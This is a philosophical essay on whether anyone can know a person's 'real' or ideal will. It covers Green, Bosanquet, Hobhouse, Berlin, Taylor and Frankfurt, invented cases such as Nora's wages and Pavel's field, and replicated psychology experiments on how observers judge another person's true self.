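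The plasterer next door is a better test case. He has drunk two pints with the same friends every Friday for forty years and has never regretted it. He does good work, reads a great deal, and brought up his children well. If lasting satisfaction is evidence of a good life, his is evidence that moderate drinking can be part of one, and that anyone who said he truly willed the abolition of drinking had misapplied the satisfaction test. A reformer could answer that he would have developed further without the beer. Perhaps he would, but the reformer would then no longer be using his satisfaction to decide.

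The reformers would have to say in advance what evidence would show they were wrong. They might agree that the town had been wrong about what the former regulars willed if most of them, asked in private after five years, wanted the pubs back. They would also have to let people leave and vote to reopen the pubs, since contentment is weak evidence when there is no alternative. Even this test would measure only satisfaction as a feeling. Green's general theory doesn't specify the five years or the majority, so someone would have to choose them.

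### Does anyone already know the ideal?

Green's defenders can say that this holds him to more than he claimed. He describes an ideal that people work out gradually, and does not say that the state already knows it. He writes that we cannot adequately say what human capabilities are, because no observed life has realised them. He also denies that a nation has a spirit apart from its members, so the government can't claim to speak for a wiser being than the citizens. Swinbank adds that Green leaves individuals to decide what counts as bettering themselves, such as becoming a good artisan or a good lecturer. Brink compares helping someone develop to helping a runner, because we can train with runners and advise them but can't run the race for them.

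This is a good reply to the charge that Green wanted officials to dictate how people should live. It also shows why a state could act on incomplete knowledge. Illiteracy would hold people back in almost any life they might choose, so the town can build a school before anyone has settled what the best life is. Heavy drunkenness plausibly holds people back in the same way, but the plasterer's two pints do not, and closing the pub restricts him rather than just advising him. If individuals decide what their own betterment is, his decision should count, and the town would have to justify the law by its benefits to other people. Tyler defends much of Green's system but doubts how far its theory of the state avoids authoritarianism.

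A different objection is that "full development" already contains a view of the good. People can develop a capacity for forgery or cruelty as well as for medicine, and a forger may deliberate with great care. Green excludes the forger by requiring that development serve a common good, and he gives precedence to the capacities associated with reason and moral goodness. Bradley acknowledges in his summary that Green's account of the highest good is circular. The highest good is the good will, or what the good will aims at, and the good will is the will for the highest good. Green thought a moral ideal could not avoid this circularity.

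Green was openly writing ethics, so it is not a problem for him that his theory contains ethical claims. In Sobel's terms, the ideal will he describes seems to *track* the good more than it makes things good. Green says that the desire for self-realisation rests on seeing that it is desirable, whatever else the person happens to want. But that limits what we can learn about a person's ideal will by studying that person. An abbess and an atheist could watch the novice for twenty years, agree about everything she did and felt, and still disagree about whether the convent had developed her or stunted her.

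## Bosanquet's real will and Hobhouse's reply

In chapter 5 of *The Philosophical Theory of the State* (1899), Bernard Bosanquet (1848–1923), a follower of Green, argued that we could find a person's ideal will by removing the contradictions between their wishes. This seems to need no prior account of human development, so perhaps even the abbess and the atheist could agree on the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Bosanquet*, he left Oxford for London after receiving a small inheritance in 1881, and became active in adult education and in social work with groups such as the Charity Organisation Society.

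### The correction procedure

Bosanquet contrasts the *actual will*, which we exert from moment to moment, with the *real will*, which is what we would will if all our wishes fitted with one another and with other people's. He thinks the two must differ because no single thing we pursue is all that we want, and because people who get what they demand are often dissatisfied. He interprets Mill's refusal to enforce slavery contracts in the same way, arguing that a man who agrees to become a slave is using his will to get rid of it, so he can't really will what he has agreed to.

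The procedure has three steps:

1. Take what a person wants now, and correct it by what they want at all other times.
2. Adjust the result to fit what other people want, after treating their wishes in the same way.
3. Accept the outcome as the person's real will, even if it comes back "in a shape in which we should not know it again".

Bosanquet says that every detail of a person's real will would follow necessarily from wishes the person actually has. He adds no new facts, whereas coherent extrapolated volition is based on what people would want if they knew more.

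Suppose Nora works in a warehouse for £15 an hour, ignoring tax, and can choose her own hours. One Friday, after a row with her supervisor, she wants to quit. But nearly everything else she wants depends on her wages, and by Saturday morning she is glad she stayed. Here the first step gives a single answer, which is to stay, and Nora would recognise it as her own.

Her other wishes are harder to reconcile. On payday she wants £450 a week to spend. On Sunday evenings she wants to work only 30 hours a week. When she visits her aunt, who is old and short of money, she wants to put £150 a week into a pension. She would have to work 40 hours a week to earn the £600 she needs for both the spending and the pension, and 30 hours would bring in only £450.

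| Plan | Hours | Earnings | Spending | Pension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up the leisure | 40 | £600 | £450 | £150 |
| Give up some spending | 30 | £450 | £300 | £150 |
| Give up the pension | 30 | £450 | £450 | £0 |
| Give up a little of each | 35 | £525 | £400 | £125 |

All four plans are consistent. Nora can satisfy any two of her wishes in full but not all three, and she can't decide which to give up by consistency alone. We could count how often she has each wish, but she has a Sunday evening every week and visits her aunt twice a year, and the rare wish may matter most. Asking her to choose seems sensible, but then the plan would follow from that choice and not from her earlier wishes.

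Higher pay would solve her problem, since at £20 an hour she could earn £600 in 30 hours. But the second step requires us to consider other people's wishes too. Suppose Nora's colleague Omar works the same hours and also wants £20, and the firm can afford only another £5 an hour between them. If Nora gets all of it, Omar gets no raise. If they split it equally, each earns £17.50 an hour, and Nora is still £75 a week short. The second step rules out paying both of them £20, but it doesn't determine how to divide the £5. We also can't work out Omar's corrected will first and then fit Nora's to it, because his depends on hers.

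In other cases, the second step gives one answer. Nora sometimes stacks boxes against a fire door because it saves her a walk. She and everyone else in the building want to be able to get out in a fire, and nobody cares much about the walk. A rule against blocking the door fits what they all want, and Nora would probably agree as soon as someone reminded her of the danger.

Bosanquet might say that this treats wishes too much like items on a list. He thinks that when people criticise their wishes, they change them as well as choose between them. In his example, a passing sexual impulse develops into love for a family, which excludes some of what the impulse was for but gives the person much more to care about. He compares this to turning a casual observation into part of a scientific theory by adding the right qualifications. Similarly, Nora might realise that what she wants on Sunday evenings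 is time with her sister, and a different shift might give her that without loss of pay.

Some conflicts do disappear in this way, but the comparison with science has a weakness. A stick half in water looks bent and feels straight, and the stick's actual shape settles which impression to correct. If Nora understands her wishes perfectly and they still conflict, it isn't clear what would settle which wish to correct. Bosanquet's test in the family example is whether a person can make a life out of what they want. That rules out a passing pleasure, but the novice could make a life out of either the convent or the city.

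### Why Bosanquet looks to the state

Nobody could carry out the whole procedure in their head. Bosanquet says that when we act, we never see even the life we want to live as a whole. But he thinks societies have been doing this work for centuries, partly by trial and error and partly through the insight of exceptional people. He calls a community's habits and institutions "the standing interpretation of all the private wills which compose it".

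Bosanquet uses "the state" to include families, trades, churches and universities, along with the political order that adjusts them to one another. He calls it the fly-wheel of our life, after the heavy wheel that keeps a machine turning steadily. It reminds us of duties, such as sanitation, that we have no wish to neglect but would otherwise forget or put off. The rule about fire doors fits this description. A law that paid a tenth of Nora's wages into a pension might fit it too, since it would do for her every week what she wants to do when she thinks of her aunt.

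Bosanquet also revises Rousseau. He thinks Rousseau would find only the will of all by asking isolated citizens for their separate opinions. He prefers Rousseau's idea of the lawgiver, but replaces the single founder with the whole history of a people's customs and laws.

This seems to make evidence of a person's will easier to find, because anyone can read a pension law, whereas an inspector of Rousseau's assembly needed to know what the voters were thinking. But the law is evidence of Nora's will only if wishes like hers helped to shape it, and insurance companies may have written it to suit themselves.

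Even a law that suits everyone may not reveal what they willed beforehand. British drivers keep left and French drivers keep right, and both rules satisfy the wish not to crash. Britain chose one of two good rules, and drivers there now have an excellent reason to want that one, but the choice did not uncover an earlier desire to drive on the left. Similarly, if the country next door put a twentieth of wages into pensions, a woman there with the same wishes as Nora would seem to have a different real will. Institutions can usefully give people a definite common will where they had none, but that is different from discovering one.

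Bosanquet's own example of the Athenian silver mines raises a further difficulty. The Athenians customarily shared out the revenue from the mines, but Themistocles proposed spending it on the fleet that later fought at Salamis. Bosanquet says that if they had refused, each thinking of his own share, they would have followed their private interests and missed the true general will. But anyone who looked for the general will in Athenian customs would have had good reason to oppose Themistocles. Bosanquet can reply that a great mind sometimes sees further than custom, but the Athenians had to decide whether Themistocles had such a mind before the battle.

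Bosanquet admits that institutions express the real will only in part, but he claims that they are much more complete than the ideas in any one person's mind at a given moment. He points out that no judge knows all the law. But the law can contain far more than any judge knows and still leave out what matters most to Nora.

Bosanquet holds that people owe loyalty to a legal order that on the whole helps them become their true selves, even when it constrains them in ways they resent or condemn. He therefore accepts Rousseau's phrase about being forced to be free, and says in a note that the individual's actual assent isn't necessary in principle. But he allows that rebellion can be a duty if the system isn't what it is claimed to be.

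### The argument from unseen implications

The best-known criticism of this theory is by Hobhouse (1918), in *The Metaphysical Theory of the State*, which began as lectures at the London School of Economics in 1917. In the dedication to his son, who was in the air force, he describes reading Hegel in a garden in Highgate when German bombers came over. He thought the raid resulted from a "false and wicked doctrine" whose foundations lay in the book he was reading.

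Hobhouse accepted an active state. Dimova-Cookson points out in *Welfarist and Moral Justifications of the Strong State* that Hobhouse defended a right to a living wage, whereas Bosanquet opposed redistribution. Hobhouse would have been more likely than Bosanquet to support a law that raised Nora's pay.

Hobhouse's first objection is that a person's will is what it is, limits included. Suppose Nora buys a motorbike and later finds that she never rides it. She may say that she didn't really want it, but Hobhouse would say that she did. Her false idea of how much she would enjoy it was as much a fact about her will as her later disappointment. This is a fair description of the purchase, but it does little to refute Bosanquet, who agrees that she had an actual will to buy the bike. Hobhouse himself accepts a contrast between a person's lasting character and what they do in passing excitement.

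Hobhouse's argument about unseen implications is stronger. Bosanquet seems to assume that people will whatever their wishes imply. Hobhouse answers that if someone shows him an unforeseen consequence of what he wills, he may well recoil from it. He thinks the act, seen with its new implications, is a different act, and that the will that chooses it is a different will.

Suppose Nora demands the higher wage without realising that the firm would pay for it by replacing Omar with a machine. It would be absurd to infer that she already wills his dismissal. When she finds out, she might press on with her demand or drop it. She now knows that she can't both get the higher wage and save Omar's job, but neither this knowledge nor her earlier wishes determine which she should give up.

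A defender of Bosanquet could say that there is still a fact about how Nora would respond if she knew, and that this response is her real will. This works well for the man at the bridge, who would plainly stop. But it changes the theory, because we would then learn her real will by telling her about Omar, or by knowing her well enough to predict her response, and not by drawing inferences from what she wants today. She might also have no settled response to predict. Hobhouse's argument shows that making a person's wishes consistent isn't enough to find their ideal will, though it doesn't show that nobody has one.

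### Is the corrected will already the person's own?

Hobhouse also objects to the word "real". He imagines showing an ordinary man, John Jones, the harmonious life he supposedly wills. Jones rejects it with scorn because it has no room for his appetites or his desire to get the better of others. When someone points out that his desires contradict one another, he says, "Consistency be hanged!" He would rather have his life in parts and make each part as good as he can. Hobhouse thinks argument alone won't persuade Jones. His emotions would have to change too, so he would have to become a different man.

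Dimova-Cookson replies that Hobhouse makes this change sound like a religious conversion, when Bosanquet means ordinary moral growth. Most people in a decent environment come to do their duty because they think it right, not just because they fear punishment. She adds that Hobhouse can hardly dismiss such growth, because he bases his own theory of liberty on it.

This is a good defence of moral growth, but it doesn't show that the person already has the later will. A boy who hates practising the violin at nine may become a devoted violinist, and it may be wise to encourage him, but it doesn't follow that he really wants to practise at nine. Bosanquet's own description is also hard to reconcile with ordinary growth. People who learn to keep their promises can usually recognise what they have come to want, while he says that a thoroughly corrected will would be unrecognisable.

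Panagakou (2001) argues in *Self-Transcendence and the Dialectic of the Finite-Infinite* that Hobhouse misread the word "real". For Hobhouse, a thing is either real or it isn't, and a passing mood is as real as any other. In Bosanquet's philosophy, reality comes in degrees, and a thing is more real the more completely it develops its nature. On this view, a Greek city-state was less real than a modern state, partly because many of its people were not citizens and could not realise their freedom.

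If Panagakou is right, Bosanquet was not simply confusing what exists with what ought to exist. But her reading supports Hobhouse's main complaint that the word "real" conceals a value judgement. We need a view about what states should be like to say that a state is more complete when it includes more people as citizens. Similarly, calling the pension plan Nora's real will means judging that a life with a pension is more complete than one with free Sundays. That may be a good judgement, but people who hear the plan called her *real* will could easily think they are being told about her psychology. Hobhouse would rather call such a will rational, harmonious or simply good, so that everyone can see what they are arguing about.

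He adds that the wishes that cause trouble aren't always shallow. A man's deep passions may conflict with his public duty or his obligations to his family, and so may his conscience, so we can't assume that a person's deepest wishes are the most harmonious ones. Dimova-Cookson accepts that Hobhouse found a tension between personal diversity and the common good. Bosanquet's defenders can say that the real will includes some diversity, since people and moral norms keep adjusting to each other. But she concedes that it would still suppress forms of self-expression that clash with the common good.

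Bosanquet also has to get from each person's real will to a single general will. Hobhouse grants that fully rational people might agree on principles, but he denies that this would make them one self. When his child has toothache, he feels pity or anxiety, not the toothache itself. Similarly, if Nora and Omar both want a pension, they are still two people who each want a separate pension.

Avital Simhony defends Bosanquet against the related charge that he dissolves individuals into a larger whole. On Simhony's reading, Bosanquet's individuals are active and self-governing, and their selves form through their relations with others. This is plausible for Nora, whose wish for a pension came from knowing her aunt. Simhony's reading makes Bosanquet's view of individuals more attractive, but it doesn't answer Hobhouse's point that separate people remain separate. Even if Nora's aunt inspired the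 wish, she may not know better than Nora how much it matters to Nora.

### Coercion in the name of the real will

Hobhouse's most serious worry is that the theory gives people an excuse for coercion. If a way of life expresses Nora's real will, forcing her into it doesn't seem to interfere with her will, and she is merely unable to judge for herself. Hobhouse says this leaves no core of freedom that the state must not touch. Yet nobody knows what the real will is, since its owner wouldn't recognise it.

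Suppose an official decides that Nora really wills the 40-hour plan with the full pension. If she protests, he can say that people often fail to recognise their real will. A second official, who thinks she really wills the 30-hour plan without a pension, can dismiss her protests the same way. Neither official has to treat her protests as evidence against his view, just as the reformer can explain away the bricklayer's resentment.

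Sweet (1995), in *Liberalism, Bosanquet and the Theory of the State*, argues that critics have misunderstood Bosanquet, who was describing the nation state in general, much as a physiologist describes the human body without claiming that everyone is healthy. A state that uses force to hinder people's self-realisation acts against its own purpose, and people may criticise it for that. Sweet also says that Bosanquet championed representative government and universal suffrage, and held that the state can't enforce morality, because it can't make anyone act from a moral motive. Panagakou adds that Bosanquet saw the state as only one stage of human development, and thought that art, philosophy and religion go beyond it.

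These replies answer the charge that Bosanquet thought every existing state was right. They also limit what institutions can reveal about a person. A composer, for example, could hardly learn from her country's laws and customs what she most wants to write. But the replies don't tell the two officials how to settle their disagreement. A general account isn't enough for that, because the officials would have to establish whether the state was helping Nora in particular to realise herself. Nora's objections wouldn't settle the matter either. According to Sweet, Bosanquet regards self-realisation as objective and distinct from what a person may want, which is partly why he concludes that people can be forced to be free.

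Dimova-Cookson also defends Bosanquet by arguing that his theory allows for dissent. In a 1917 essay, Bosanquet says a man who sees a reason to rebel has a social duty to do so. This makes room for reformers and conscientious objectors, who often appeal to values they learned from the society they are criticising. But suppose a conscript refuses to fight because he believes the war is wrong. The government says the general will requires him to serve, and he says it requires him to refuse. Both are appealing to the common good, and Bosanquet's procedure gives an onlooker no way to determine which of them is right.

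Hobhouse's argument therefore still works as a warning about how officials could use the idea of a real will, even though Bosanquet set limits on what the state could do. Like the town that closed its pubs, a government that wants Nora to save for a pension can point to the cost to other people if she doesn't, and she can question its figures. If the government instead claims that saving is her real will, she will find the claim much harder to dispute, because nobody expects her to recognise that will.

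## Berlin's objection, and experiments on how people judge another's true self

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), originally a 1958 lecture at Oxford, Isaiah Berlin explained how officials can come to believe that a person has a will they don't recognise, and act on it with a clear conscience. Berlin defined *negative liberty* as the area in which a person can act without interference from others, and *positive liberty* as being one's own master, which depends on who or what controls one's choices. People ruled by a despot who leaves them alone have a good deal of negative liberty, though they have no say in the government.

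Gerald MacCallum denied in 1967 that Berlin's two concepts of liberty are distinct. As Quentin Skinner explains in *A Third Concept of Liberty*, in the London Review of Books, MacCallum thought that freedom is always an agent's freedom from some constraint on doing or becoming something. This formula is useful even if Berlin was right, because it shows that whether someone is free depends on what counts as part of her. If the smoker's craving is part of her, nothing constrains her as she drives to the tobacconist, but if the craving is a constraint on her, then "she" must be only part of the person driving.

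### From self-mastery to coercion

Berlin thinks that the wish to be one's own master is harmless at first, but that people have drawn terrible conclusions from it. Suppose the government wants to add the field of a farmer called Pavel to a collective farm. Pavel is invented, but the steps are Berlin's:

1. Pavel wants to be his own master.
2. Other people aren't all that can master him. When he drinks the money he had saved for seed and then regrets it, he seems to have a higher self that plans and a lower self that gives in to impulse.
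3. The higher self is the real Pavel, and it has to discipline the lower one.
4. The real Pavel belongs to something wider, such as a class, a church or a nation, and shares its will.
5. The officials see what this wider self wills more clearly than Pavel does.
6. So when they take his field, they are carrying out his own will, and he is free even while he fights them.

Most people have regretted acting on an impulse, and it seems natural to say that the impulse overcame them. The idea of a wider self is much less natural, but Berlin thinks officials don't need it. If reasoning leads everyone to the same answers, an official can consult his own reason instead of asking Pavel, and treat Pavel's disagreement as proof that Pavel isn't yet rational.

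According to Berlin, this shortcut rests on four assumptions. The first is that everyone has one true purpose, which is to direct themselves by reason. The second is that the aims of all rational beings fit into a single harmonious pattern. The third is that people come into conflict only because some of them aren't rational enough. The fourth is that fully rational people would all obey the same laws and be wholly free in obeying them. Berlin doubts that anyone can prove any of these. If the aims of rational people can conflict, the official can no longer work out what Pavel wants by thinking about what he himself wants, since a perfectly rational farmer might want to keep a field that a perfectly rational official wants to take.

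Spisiak (2023), in *Isaiah Berlin's Liberal Humanism*, reads Berlin as opposed both to dividing a person into parts and to merging people into larger wholes. Anyone who does either stops treating the individual human being as the one who chooses. Berlin's targets include Rousseau, Green and Bosanquet, though he calls Green's liberalism mild and humane.

### The logical claim and the historical claim

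Berlin's logical claim is that what Pavel would choose if he were a different sort of man is not what he chooses. Berlin calls equating the two a "monstrous impersonation". To see what this excludes, take a case he mentions, compulsory protection against smallpox. Suppose Pavel refuses the vaccine, and officials hold him down and give it to him. They might say any of these things:

- The vaccine is good for him.
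- He would agree to it if he understood the disease.
- He has really chosen it, so nobody is forcing him.

Berlin accepts that the vaccine can be good for Pavel, or that Pavel would agree to it if he were wiser, and he thinks such facts sometimes justify force. He objects only to saying that Pavel has chosen it. Officials who appeal to Pavel's good still have to show that the benefit is worth holding him down for, but if they say he has chosen the vaccine, they have nothing to justify and can ignore his struggling.

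This argument is good but narrow, because it is about the authority question and leaves open whether there is a fact about what Pavel would want if he knew more. A theory of the ideal will can accept everything Berlin says here, provided it doesn't describe the ideal will as a choice the person has already made. The argument also doesn't count against the officer at Mill's bridge. Berlin mentions the bridge on the way to much more alarming cases, but the officer relies on the man's existing wish not to fall into the river, and doesn't have to appeal to what an imagined, better version of the man would want.

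Berlin claims that positive liberty has historically been easier to abuse than negative liberty, because the idea of self-mastery already suggests a man divided against himself. He admits that people can abuse negative liberty in the same way, by saying that others must not interfere with the "real" man, rather than the one with ordinary wishes. He cites Fichte, who said that nobody has rights against reason, and Comte, who asked why we should allow free thinking in politics if we don't allow it in chemistry.

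These quotations show that some thinkers reached the conclusion Berlin feared, but not that governments coerced more people as a result. A government that wanted Pavel's field badly enough could probably have found another excuse to take it. To show an increase in coercion, one would have to compare these governments with others that justified coercion by appeal to security or the word of God, and Berlin doesn't attempt this.

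Some readers think Berlin exaggerated, because several versions of positive liberty don't logically justify coercion. They also think his historical warning has little relevance for liberals now. *The Psychological Dangers of Positive Liberty* 

finds a psychological claim in the lecture alongside the logical and historical ones, that positive liberty invites people to pass off coercion as liberation in a predictable way. The essay considers European proposals to ban the Muslim veil in the name of freeing the women who wear it. On this reading, Berlin's claim is about how people think, and psychologists can test parts of it.

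### Is positive liberty the culprit?

*What (If Anything) is Wrong with Positive Liberty?*, an article in *Critical Review*, concludes that three of Berlin's worries may be reasonable ones about any concept of liberty but are not compelling criticisms of positive liberty in particular. Berlin's own text gives this conclusion some support.

The *inner-citadel worry* is that someone who can't get what he wants could become free by ceasing to want it. Berlin compares this to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off. But he also raises the same worry against Mill, whom he takes to define negative liberty as being able to do what one wishes. On that definition, a tyrant could liberate his subjects by training them to like what he gives them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that defenders of negative liberty usually avoid this by defining freedom in terms of whatever a person *might*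 want to do, so that a contented slave is still unfree.

The *moralization worry* is that freedom comes to mean doing what is right, so that stopping people from acting badly takes no freedom from them. Negative liberty can have the same problem: if only unjust interference counts as interference, a burglar in prison has lost no liberty. The *tyranny worry* is that rulers will oppress people in the name of their real selves, but Berlin has already conceded that negative liberty gives rulers the same opportunity for oppression.

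So the article seems right about the logic. It is harder to say whether it answers Berlin's comparison, since one idea can be abused more than another even if both are open to abuse.

### Being wrong about one's own purposes

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor replied to Berlin's followers in *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979). He begins with obstacles that other people put in our way. A new traffic light stops drivers many times a day, while a ban on worship stops believers perhaps once a week, but everyone thinks the ban is the greater loss of freedom. Taylor observes that Albania, which had abolished religion, probably had fewer traffic lights per head than Britain, yet nobody would call it the freer country for that reason. So to measure freedom we have to ask how much the blocked purposes matter, and not just count the actions that others prevent.

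Taylor argues that once we do that, some obstacles turn out to be inside us. A man's irrational fear of speaking in public may keep him out of the career he most wants, and his spite may be ruining a relationship he would hate to lose. It makes sense to say he would be freer without either. He can also be mistaken about which of his purposes matter most. Taylor concludes that a person can't be the final authority on whether he is free.

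Taylor knows that this sounds like the beginning of the argument that ended with soldiers in Pavel's field, but he doesn't take it that far. He accepts that a friend who knows us very well may be able to advise us. He denies that any official body could have a doctrine for putting people right, because people differ in what would fulfil them.

Taylor is surely right that people make mistakes of this kind, and Berlin never denies it. But in Taylor's most convincing cases, the person eventually sees the mistake. The man who fears public speaking gives a speech, nothing terrible happens, and he is glad to be rid of the fear. Taylor's argument is much less useful when the person never agrees. If the novice's sister says that the novice is wrong about how much her vocation matters to her, and the novice disagrees, Taylor's view is that either could be right, but he doesn't explain how to find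 out which.

### Letting the person's own desires decide

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), a paper by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt about free will rather than politics, offers a way to tell a person's own will from a craving without asking an outsider what is good for her. People have desires about their desires. The smoker has a first-order desire for a cigarette and a higher-order desire not to be moved by it. Frankfurt would say that when she gives in, the craving moves her against her own will.

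Another smoker might be just as addicted but delighted with her habit, and would take steps to restore the craving if it faded. Unlike the first woman's craving, hers isn't alien to her. An official who wants to close the tobacconist's in the name of the smokers' higher selves can't claim her support, because her higher-order desires favor smoking. This is a large improvement on the argument that Berlin attacks. The higher self no longer has to be rational or good, or part of a nation, and we can usually learn a person's higher-order desires by asking her.

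One difficulty is Berlin's tyrant, who trains people to want what he gives them. A thorough tyrant would also train them to be glad that they want it. John Christman's theory of positive liberty, which the Stanford entry describes, deals with this by making freedom depend on how a desire was formed. In Christman's view, a Muslim woman who follows her community's strict teachings is unfree if indoctrination or deceit produced her wish to conform. She is free if she knew of other reasonable options, could really have taken them, and weighed them up. On this view, her freedom doesn't depend on what she wants, so forcing her to act in a particular way, for example by banning the veil, could never make her freer, whatever her history.

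That blocks the move to coercion. But it doesn't tell us what the woman would have wanted without the indoctrination, and it requires facts about her past that may be hard to get. Everyone's wishes are shaped by their past, so someone has to decide whether her mother's influence was upbringing or indoctrination, and people may be quicker to call it indoctrination when they dislike the result.

Gary Watson, in *Free Agency* (1975), asked why higher-order desires should have any special authority, since they are only more desires. The smoker's wish to be free of her craving may come from years of reading magazines that made her ashamed of it, and the craving may be closer to what she really wants. We could ask whether she wants to have that wish, then whether she wants to have that further want, and so on for ever. Frankfurt replied that a person can commit herself decisively to one of her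 desires, after which the further questions no longer need answering. Watson thought this arbitrary unless something explained why her commitment settled the matter.

His own proposal was to look at what a person *values*, meaning what she judges worth doing, as opposed to what she merely feels like doing. In one of his examples, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his racket into his opponent's face, but sees nothing to be said for it. This case is easy because the player would tell us so himself. Psychologists have found that when observers have to judge someone from outside, their beliefs about what he values, and about whether he is weak-willed, depend partly on their own moral judgements. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, trace this to what observers believe about the person's true self.

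### Experiments on the true self

*The True Self* (Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, 2017) reviews research on how ordinary people use this idea. People see only some of a person's traits as who that person really is, deep down, and how they choose those traits matters for Berlin's argument.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) gave people short stories about a stranger who had changed. In one story, a man who used to mistreat ethnic minorities now treats them with respect. Other participants read the same story in reverse. Each of the 130 participants in the first study read about four improvements, four changes for the worse, and four neutral changes, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. For each change, they said whether the cause was the man's "true self" (defined as the deepest, most essential aspect of his being), his "surface self" (things he had learned from society or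 other people), or neither. They also rated how true he was now being to his deepest self.

Participants were more likely to credit the true self with improvements than with changes for the worse. The effect was large, with a partial eta squared of 0.39 for the choice and 0.33 for the rating. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in answers associated with the kind of change, after excluding variation explained by the other factors in the analysis.

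Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the study with 803 Americans and found the same pattern with smaller effects, 0.20 for the choice and 0.22 for the rating. Their study was a registered report, meaning that reviewers accepted the plan before data collection began. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists it as a successful replication, the only one in its atlas entry for *Value Judgments and the True Self*.

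The details in Lee and Feldman's manuscript complicate the claim that people think everyone is good deep down. Participants attributed about 68% of improvements to the true self, but also 54% of changes for the worse and 37% of neutral changes, so part of the effect size comes from the neutral stories. In two of the eight moral stories, participants chose the true self more often when the person got worse. Of those who read about a boss improving, 44% chose the true self, against 59% of those who read about the boss getting worse. For a story about a romantic partner, the figures were 63% and 68%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On the rating scale, however, all eight stories went in the expected direction.

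The second study by Newman and colleagues bears more directly on Berlin's objection. They asked 201 people about changes in a person that either liberals or conservatives would be more likely to welcome. The conservative changes included an atheist becoming religious and an unpatriotic person becoming patriotic. The liberal changes included a sexist coming to believe in equality and someone who denied global warming coming to support the environment. Participants rated how much each change brought out something that had always been deep within the person. Liberals gave relatively higher ratings to the liberal changes and conservatives to the conservative ones, but the effect was small, at 0.04, and the confidence interval extended down to zero.

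In Lee and Feldman's replication it was much larger, at 0.35. These are the average ratings on their nine-point scale:

| Participants | Changes in a liberal direction | Changes in a conservative direction |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Liberals and conservatives read the same sentences about the same strangers. Liberals rated the liberal changes 1.22 points higher than the conservative ones, and conservatives rated them 1.06 points lower. The effect may be larger partly because Lee and Feldman let people call themselves independent or something else, which 171 did, while the original study made everyone choose between liberal and conservative.

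Values may not explain the whole difference. In one of the conservative changes, a homosexual man became heterosexual. A liberal might deny that this revealed his true self because she thinks people are born with their sexual orientation, which is a belief about psychology rather than a moral judgement. One of the liberal changes was a greedy person becoming generous, which many conservatives would welcome. This may be why conservatives still gave the liberal changes a middling score.

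Another case in this research describes a man who believes that homosexuality is wrong but desires other men. Liberals were more likely to assign the desire to his true self, while conservatives were more likely to assign the belief. Participants seem to have sided with whichever part of the man they agreed with. If he wishes he could be rid of the desire, anyone applying Frankfurt's test would conclude that it isn't the one he wants to act on, so many liberal participants evidently weren't using that test. Participants also weren't simply siding with reason against passion, as Berlin's rationalists do.

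### Misanthropes and other cultures

In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues (2018) tested in two ways whether these results depend on the participants being Americans who think well of other people.

They first gave 280 Americans either six stories of improvement or six of decline, along with a questionnaire measuring how little they trusted other people. The more misanthropic participants were more likely to predict that a reformed character would return to his bad ways. But misanthropy had no detectable effect on their judgements about the true self. Even the most misanthropic rated the improved characters as truer to themselves than the corrupted ones (5.92 versus 4.10 on a nine-point scale). That group had only about 40 people, so the study could have missed a modest difference between misanthropes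 and others.

Another 280 people read a story that never mentioned a true self. In one version, a professional assassin decides to give up killing, but the next day the money tempts him and he kills again. In the other, he decides to go on killing, but gives in to the feeling that it is wrong and looks for peaceful work. Both men act against their considered decision. Participants, including the misanthropes among them, were more inclined to see weakness of will in the man who gave in to the money than in the man who gave in to his conscience. This suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on the flattering sound of the words "true self".

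The cross-cultural study used the twelve stories from the original experiment, translated where necessary. The researchers chose Colombia, Singapore and Russia because people there tend to think of themselves more in terms of their relationships than Americans do. They checked this by asking participants to complete twenty sentences beginning "I am", and the American answers were the most individualistic. The table gives the effect sizes alongside those from the other two studies.

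| Sample | People analysed | Effect on the choice | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newman and colleagues, online | 130 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Lee and Feldman, USA | 803 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| De Freitas and colleagues, USA | 119 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Colombia | 204 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Singapore | 102 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Russia | 126 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

In all four countries, participants linked the true self more with improvements than with declines or neutral changes. This is good evidence that the pattern is not peculiar to Americans, but weaker evidence that it is universal, because the Colombian, Singaporean and Russian participants came from universities and were mostly in their early twenties. The researchers also excluded 68 of the 170 Singaporeans for failing an attention check.

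It is less clear why people think this way. In Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, an online discussion of the review by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, one critic suggested that the idea of a good true self protects our reputations, and another that it is a form of the general tendency to overrate ourselves. The reply was that people judge others' true selves just as generously, which neither explanation predicts.

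### What follows for claims about another person's will

The experiments support part of Berlin's psychological claim. His official consults his own reason and thinks he has consulted Pavel's, and the participants similarly relied on their own values to judge a stranger's true self. They had little else to go on, because they were given only a sentence or two about someone "different from you in almost every way". Officials who make rules for millions of people are often in much the same position. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed coherent extrapolated volition, warns against acting even on a friend's supposed volition.

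But participants in these studies didn't coerce anyone or say they would. A conservative can believe the atheist was religious deep down and still think he should be left in peace. The studies also don't test what happens when observers know someone well. A sister who has talked to the novice every week for ten years might rely much less on her own values, or she might just have more material to read them into. Researchers could test this by giving observers with opposite values more and more information about one person and seeing whether their judgements converge.

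The results don't show that there is no true self either. Strohminger and colleagues are sceptical about it, because what people count as the true self depends so much on who is looking, and because nobody can observe it. Those are reasons to distrust observers' judgments, but they don't settle whether a true self exists. If jurors who dislike a defendant are readier to convict him, we should be wary of their verdict, but their dislike has no bearing on whether he took the money. The experiments do take away one kind of evidence, which is an observer's own sense of certainty. An official may feel certain that he can see what Pavel really wants, but he would probably feel the same if he were projecting his own wishes onto Pavel.

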